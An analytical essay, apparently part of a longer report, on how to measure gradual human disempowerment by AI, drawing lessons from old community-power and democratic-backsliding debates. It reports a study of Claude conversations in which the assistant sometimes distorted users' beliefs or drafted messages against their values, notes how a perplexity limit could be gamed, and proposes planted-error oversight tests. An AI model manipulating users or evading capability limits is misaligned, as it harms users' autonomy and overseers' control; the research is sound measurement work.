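They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

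A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, these ratings measure the *potential* for disempowerment. The larger model also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user's regret over sending a message that Claude wrote.

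| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The model detected no cases of users visibly adopting value judgments that were not their own. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

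These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. They also think the measured rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

Rating errors, on the other hand, could make the rates too high. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent rated severe. In a validation test, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. But there are only four levels, so random guesses would be that close at least half the time, and a moderate conversation rated severe would still be within one level. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

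The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025, and a shift toward riskier topics did not explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users may also submit fewer complaints about them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

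Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. User approval is therefore a poor indicator of whether someone has kept their independence.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) takes this problem further, arguing that culture forms the preferences people use to judge it, so if AI changes what they want, they may never feel a loss. This is a serious problem for surveys, but it also makes the claim hard to test, like Lukes's argument that power can stop people from having grievances. Some of Claude's users did notice, and wrote of their messages, "it wasn't me".

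The study of Claude is a limited test of gradual disempowerment because it covers one company's users in single conversations, while Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis is about whole societies. People could use AI assistants wisely and still lose their jobs and political importance to other AI systems.

### A score for human agency

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki represented the influence of all humanity with a single number, H<sub>agency</sub>(t), which runs from 0 for no meaningful human agency at time t to 1 for strong human influence. They did not calculate it for any year or country, and they called the 0-to-1 interval "an orientation, not a calibrated scale".

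They define meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. People can have this agency without supervising everything. They admit that deciding whether a loss of agency is serious enough to count as an existential catastrophe involves "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented".

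This admission matters because the choice can determine the score. Suppose one-tenth of the people in one country have full influence and the rest have none, while everyone in another country has one-tenth of full influence. The average is 0.1 in both, but most people would not consider the two countries equally free. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the question of distribution to whoever applies the scale.

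They treat permanence separately, defining Q<sub>agency</sub> as the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of agency if a hazardous process F occurs. A country under a temporary dictatorship could have a low H<sub>agency</sub> and a high Q<sub>agency</sub>, because its people would probably recover their influence. Estimating Q<sub>agency</sub> therefore takes more than observing how much influence people have today.

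### Does delegating mean losing power?

Many people would say that letting a machine do something is a use of power, just as a manager who hires an accountant still controls the business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more exact by defining control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense is always relative to a person or group and to a level, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

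A city might let an AI system plan its garbage routes. Officials would no longer decide which street comes first, but they would still set the budget and could replace the system. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has not lost power in their sense.

The objection is right about Kulveit and colleagues' indicator of corporate decisions, which could rise for years without any loss of control. But it doesn't refute their hypothesis, because they predict that people will also lose the means to take decisions back. If the city no longer employs anyone who can plan routes, and every supplier uses the same AI model, the right to replace the system is worth much less. Researchers who count delegated decisions would also need to count how often people tried to reverse the delegation and succeeded.

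Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining any, if AI disrupts the things they rely on. An indicator of how much AI systems decide would miss this loss.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as a passive recipient of technology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and neglect strikes, political movements and differences between countries. He thinks European labor protections or Chinese state control could lead to quite different results from American policy.

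He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the later riots against threshing machines. He concedes that the direct impact of both was often short-lived. But today's workers may be better organized, and American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies and countries that refuse to adopt AI to lose out to those that adopt it, and they think AI could help governments prevent revolts. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that human influence will decline smoothly or uniformly, but no good reason to think resistance will succeed.

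His argument also affects how to read any indicator. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A published measure of disempowerment could provoke opposition that stops the trend, making the original forecast look wrong.

### Taxes and a "hoax"

Some writers already use the hypothesis to argue for new laws. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Its evidence includes the claim that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their governments spend heavily on citizens but allow them little political power.

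On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). He was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had asked for more government oversight, and said that limits on AI would please only China. By early November, Reuters reported, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China.

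Trump's posts about a takeover did not mention labor's share of GDP or conversations with Claude. But once AI risk has become a partisan subject, people may judge even a jobs figure by who produced it. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Joe Biden, co-founded RAISE US, which helped produce the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs. The researchers themselves warned about interest rates, which is a reason to take that estimate seriously, whatever the group's politics.

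### What outsiders may see and publish

AI companies hold much of the evidence. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study on other assistants, but only a company can give researchers its users' conversations.

The terms for outside evaluators have developed around testing the abilities and behavior of AI models, rather than measuring the loss of human influence. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test unreleased models using their own methods. The nonprofit METR, one of the main evaluators, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

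METR has sometimes seen information that the public has not. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see what the companies removed.

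Outside evaluators have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, which may publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

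These arrangements are better than relying on companies' own reports, but they were not designed to study how much influence users have. An evaluator who can test a model for dangerous abilities may have no way to follow its users for a year.

The choice of a measure becomes more contentious when it determines what a company may build. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company might, for example, keep a model within a perplexity limit by holding back its text prediction,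 yet make it more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward that kind of training.

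## Which cautions from the old dispute apply to measuring AI disempowerment?

The community power debate suggests six cautions for measuring whether humans are losing influence to AI. Most come from mistakes made in the debate, and one comes from something Dahl did well. They do not all apply equally to AI. Researchers can switch off an AI system for a month and observe the effects, which they could not do with New Haven's bankers, but much of the evidence on AI is private.

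### 1. Say beforehand what would count against the claim

Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative and liberal appointments in Baltimore as nondecisions. They had not said in advance which appointments would count against their claim, so no appointment could count against it.

Claims about AI can go wrong in the same way. If people complain that AI runs their lives, a researcher can cite the complaints as evidence of lost influence. If people are content, the researcher can say that AI has changed what they want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that no economy or state has ever been able to do without human work, so there is no earlier case for comparison. The opposite claim can be just as hard to test, since someone who doubts the danger can call every delegated decision a free choice.

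In an invented example, an AI system drafts a city's decisions on building permits. Officials must approve each draft but may change it, and they accept 950 of 1,000 drafts unchanged.

The drafts may be good, and the officials may read and agree with them. Or the officials may have stopped reading, or may disagree but find it too much trouble to make changes. Any of these would produce a high rate of acceptance, so we cannot tell from the figure of 950 which is right. Asking the officials whether they like the system would not help much either, because Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations with a potential for disempowerment. Deferring to the system is also not bad in itself. Sharma and colleagues regard deference as harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that do not fit their values.

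Three tests would say more:

- **Planted errors.** Researchers slip 40 faulty drafts in among the real ones, such as a permit for a house too close to the property line, and intercept any that officials approve. Officials who accept everything at the usual rate would stop about 2 of the 40. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because anyone would notice a skyscraper in a back garden.
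- **A trial without the system.** Officials decide 200 applications, chosen at random, without a draft. If they refuse 30 percent of these and only 15 percent of the others, the drafts are changing the outcomes. This doesn't show which decisions are better.
- **The cost of overruling.** Suppose changing a draft requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. The city drops both requirements for half the files, again chosen at random. If acceptance of those drafts falls to 80 percent, much of the earlier agreement came from the paperwork.

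| Test | If officials check and agree with the drafts | If officials have lost control |
|---|---|---|
| 40 planted errors | They stop most of them | They stop about 2 |
| 200 applications without drafts | Similar decisions, made in reasonable time | Different decisions, or long delays |
| Easier overruling | Acceptance stays near 95 percent | Acceptance falls |

The results may be mixed. Officials who notice 35 of the errors but approve 20 of those anyway, because a correction takes a day, know their job but have little practical authority. Officials who no longer read the drafts will keep accepting them even when objecting is easy, so the test of overruling would miss this problem, which the planted errors would reveal.

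The timing of the trial also matters. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an index of disempowerment as the value a person could have attained without an AI adviser, minus the value the person can expect with one, judged by the person's original goals. Suppose the permit office scored 70 out of 100 by its own standards before it had the system and scores 60 with it, so the index is 10. If the city holds its first trial five years later, the staff may have forgotten much of the building code and score only 50 on their own. The system would then seem to help by 10 points, although the office is 10 points worse off than before it had the system. The city should run the trial before it adopts the system, or keep some officials working without it. The paper leaves out the harder case in which the adviser changes the person's goals.

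Before they begin, researchers should publish the results they expect and the results that would make them withdraw a claim of disempowerment. For example, they might agree to withdraw it if officials stop at least 30 planted errors, make much the same decisions without the system, and do not change more drafts when changes are easy to make. Anyone who still insists that the system has shaped the officials' judgment in some hidden way should have to name another observation that could prove them wrong.

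This caution applies almost completely to single offices and companies. It is harder to apply to a whole society, which cannot run a trial without AI. But proponents of gradual disempowerment could still commit to a prediction, such as that governments and companies will find it harder each year to take back decisions they have delegated to AI. If delegation grows while reversals stay as common and as easy as they are now, that would count against the hypothesis.

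### 2. Report several indicators, and say where they disagree

In the old dispute, each camp usually had its own method, and each dismissed the other's findings by attacking the method used. Blankenship used both the reputational and decisional methods in the same two towns, which was more informative because readers could see how far the lists of leaders overlapped.

AI researchers could easily divide in the same way, with worried researchers citing labor's falling share of income and skeptics citing steady employment. Each kind of evidence also has weaknesses. The academic network Democratic Erosion (2025) notes in its *Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* that expert judgments are more open to bias, that more objective measures may miss things that are hard to count, and that records of events are hard to add up for comparisons between countries. In the permit office, the acceptance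 rate is objective but uninformative, an outside inspector would notice more but would be influenced by personal opinions, and angry applicants' appeals are vivid but hard to compare with another city's.

Combining the indicators into one score would hide the differences between them. For example, if officials stop nine in ten errors but cannot work without the system, an average would not show either fact.

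Using several indicators also helps less if they share a source, as the overlapping reviews of community power research did. For example, three measures from one company's usage logs are not independent checks.

### 3. Say whose influence, over which decisions, and since when

Much of the argument over whether the bank and Yale "ruled" New Haven was about how to label facts that both sides could accept. Hunter and Dahl had also looked at different sets of decisions.

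The word "disempowered" can cause the same problem. In the permit office, the officials may have lost influence over individual permits, while the city council still writes the zoning rules. Applicants may have gained if they now wait two days instead of six weeks, or lost if nobody can explain a refusal. The company that supplies the system may have gained influence over what counts as a normal house. A headline saying that "humans" have lost control of permits would be true of only some of these people.

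The starting date can change the conclusion too. If the same officials used to accept 940 of every 1,000 drafts from junior clerks, the AI system has hardly changed how often officials object. It may have made the clerks redundant, but that is a different kind of loss.

This caution matters more for AI than it did for cities, because claims about AI disempowerment are often about humanity as a whole. Sharma and colleagues limited their definition to one person in one situation, and described gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. Sienicki and Sienicki write that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment.

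### 4. Design the study with opponents, and disclose who pays and who grants access

Dahl set out his test for a ruling elite in 1958 without getting Hunter or Mills to accept it. His critics later rejected the test, and each side thought it had won. Psychologists now sometimes use adversarial collaboration, in which people who expect opposite results agree on a study's design before they collect data.

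At the permit office, the officials' union might expect to find that officials have lost control, while the supplier might expect to find that they are content. The two could agree on how many errors to plant, how obvious to make them, and how many the officials must stop. They might still disagree about the results, but neither could easily accuse the other of rigging the test.

Funders can limit a study without dictating its findings. The Social Science Research Council, for example, would not pay for some of the interviews that Eulau's group wanted. AI researchers should therefore disclose their funding and access, and publish what they asked a company for and did not get.

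Sharma and colleagues listed their affiliations on the first page, which is good disclosure but no substitute for collaborating with opponents. A similar study with a skeptic such as Jedlička as a coauthor would be harder to dismiss, whatever it found.

This caution applies only in part, because Hunter and Dahl could interview people directly, whereas a company can refuse to give a skeptical researcher access.

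### 5. Keep the raw records

If Dahl had not let Domhoff read his interview transcripts, the later argument over New Haven would have relied far more on memory.

Records of AI use are plentiful but often too private to share. Sharma and colleagues worked with Clio, a tool that summarizes conversations and groups the summaries so researchers don't have to read what users wrote. This protects users, but it prevents critics from comparing a rating with the conversation behind it, the way Domhoff could compare Dahl's book with an interview. Researchers could ask some users to consent to sharing their conversations, or seal an archive for a fixed period, as the United States does with individual census records.

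The permit office has an easier job because it can keep every draft and final decision, and record how long each official spent and which version of the system wrote the draft.

AI research has an extra reason to keep records, because the raters change. An AI model rated the conversations in the Claude study. If a newer model rates conversations from 2028 and finds more problems, users may be worse off or the new model may be stricter. Researchers can check by having the new model rate the old conversations, which requires keeping them.

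### 6. Keep the series going when attention fades

By the early 1970s most scholars had moved on from community power, and nobody kept measuring it in the same cities by the same method. Hunter, Jennings and Stone each studied Atlanta, decades apart in some cases, but they used different methods, so it is hard to tell how much their accounts differ because the city changed.

A single study will hardly detect a gradual loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods resembling time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over the years, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects, but says that the concept needs a clearer definition first.

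A modest series of measurements would be enough. The main sample in the Claude study came from one week in December 2025, and Anthropic could repeat it every December with the same definitions. But the company might lose interest, or the results might become embarrassing. The series would be safer if a national statistics office or a foundation with a ten-year commitment ran it, provided that companies agreed to supply the data.

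### A recent test: is democracy declining?

Political scientists have lately had a similar argument about *democratic backsliding*, the weakening of democratic institutions, usually by people who hold office. The main source of data is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Thousands of experts answer detailed questions about the countries they know, such as whether the government censors the media. V-Dem combines the answers into scores from 0 to 1, and its electoral index is meant to measure Dahl's polyarchy.

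Democracy scores had been falling for some years when Andrew Little and Anne Meng published *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgment to record, and found little sign of it. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Of the 234 leaders who reached the end of their legal terms from 2000 to 2018, 60 tried to evade the limit, with no clear trend over time. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists were being murdered.

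Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become gloomier as news about backsliding multiplied. If they all read the same alarming coverage, they might all mark countries down a little. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for individual experts who are unusually harsh, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

V-Dem's Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They agreed that the model probably could not correct for all the experts becoming stricter at once, but they looked for signs of this bias. If experts had generally become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Yet from 2012 to 2022, scores fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. More pessimistic experts should also have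 lowered their earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any past score in the recent updates, and those who did had not become systematically more pessimistic.

The first result is fairly good evidence against a strong, uniform bias. The second is weaker evidence, because revising old answers is tedious, and an expert whose standards have changed may apply the new standards only to later answers.

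Knutsen and colleagues also criticized the "objective" measures. In one of Little and Meng's main sources, two people coding the same election agreed 83 percent of the time on average. Even a measure that everybody codes identically can be a bad one. For example, everyone would agree that North Korea has "democratic" in its official name, but it isn't a democracy.

V-Dem's researchers then ran an experiment. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who took part in V-Dem's 2024 ratings. They registered their analyses in advance and thanked Little and Meng for comments on the design. Half the experts answered a question about democracy worldwide before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered it afterward. If thinking about the world's troubles makes experts harsher, the first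 group should give lower ratings.

Experts who had first thought about global democracy gave slightly gloomier answers on the democracy question, averaging 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also gloomier about the trend in their country's restaurants, by 0.08, and that difference was significant. Marquardt and colleagues took this as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood. But the uncertainty range for the democracy question runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. The experiment also changed only what the experts had just been thinking about. Before it began, 88 percent of them already believed that democracy had declined around the world, and changing the order of questions could not undo that.

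This dispute went better than the one over community power, and several of the cautions help to explain why. Both sides named observations that would count against them. Little and Meng said that major backsliding ought to show up in ruling parties winning more often, and V-Dem's researchers said what bias would look like. V-Dem had also published each expert's ratings and kept old versions of its data, so researchers could check for revisions. Little and Meng could make less use of the Polity data, which stops in 2018.

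However, the opponents did not fully agree on a test. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng praised the checks for bias but wrote that none directly tested the kind of bias they had proposed. They conceded that their own measures captured "only part of the picture". They still wanted to know why, if leaders were weakening people's rights, those leaders weren't staying in power longer. That is a fair question, though a leader can do a lot of damage and still lose an election.

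Reporting several indicators was useful here as well. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices and found a later and milder decline than some of the indices had suggested. A reader who saw only the expert scores or only the election results would have missed this middle possibility.

The caution about whose influence and since when proved the hardest to follow. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual report, averaged the same scores in four ways:

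| How the average treats countries | Level of democracy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | Back to 1995 |
| Larger territories count more | Back to 1989 |
| Larger populations count more | Back to 1978 |
| Larger economies count more | Lowest in over 50 years |

None of these is wrong. The population figure is for the average person and the first figure is for the average country. But the report gives the most prominence to the return to 1978. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators objected in a commentary in the report itself. They stood by the data but criticized "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty, and noted that the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries had not changed significantly in the past year. In a statement on the same data, V-Dem's steering committee wrote that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in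 2015.

So people who shared a dataset and a project still disagreed about the main finding, but they agreed on the largest recent change. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal democracy index in a single year, and even the upper end of V-Dem's range for 2025, 0.62, is well below 0.75.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hunter and Dahl each mostly described a city at one time, although Dahl added a long history. Many AI indicators are dated, so researchers can follow the same office, occupation or group of users from before a system arrived. They can also assign the system at random, as in the permit trial. This makes some questions about AI easier to answer than the old questions about elites. But researchers lose the chance to measure a starting point as people adopt the systems, and for many offices it is already too late.

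The politics of the two debates also differ. Most of the well-known critics of pluralism in the 1960s were on the left, and readers could often guess a scholar's politics from what the scholar found about a city. Concern about AI is less tied to left or right. A union organizer may worry about wages, while a religious conservative may worry that parents and churches will lose influence. The heads of some AI companies have asked for more government oversight of their own products. Concern about AI could become more partisan, especially if more politicians follow Trump in calling the danger a hoax.

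Even in the argument over backsliding, the same scholar could be both skeptical and alarmed. In *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way welcomed Little and Meng's skepticism and called earlier claims of a worldwide decline overstated. Yet Nord and colleagues cite Levitsky as saying that the United States now has a type of authoritarian government. These views are consistent, because he doubted the global trend and was alarmed about one country.

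These cautions come mainly from one historical case, which cannot prove a general rule. Community power research also faded because fieldwork was expensive and national surveys were attractive, and it might have faded just as fast if Hunter and Dahl had designed a study together. V-Dem's better record may owe as much to steady funding and a large staff as to its openness. The best reason to plant errors in a permit office is that the test can distinguish two explanations that the acceptance rate cannot, and this reason does not depend on the history of community power research.
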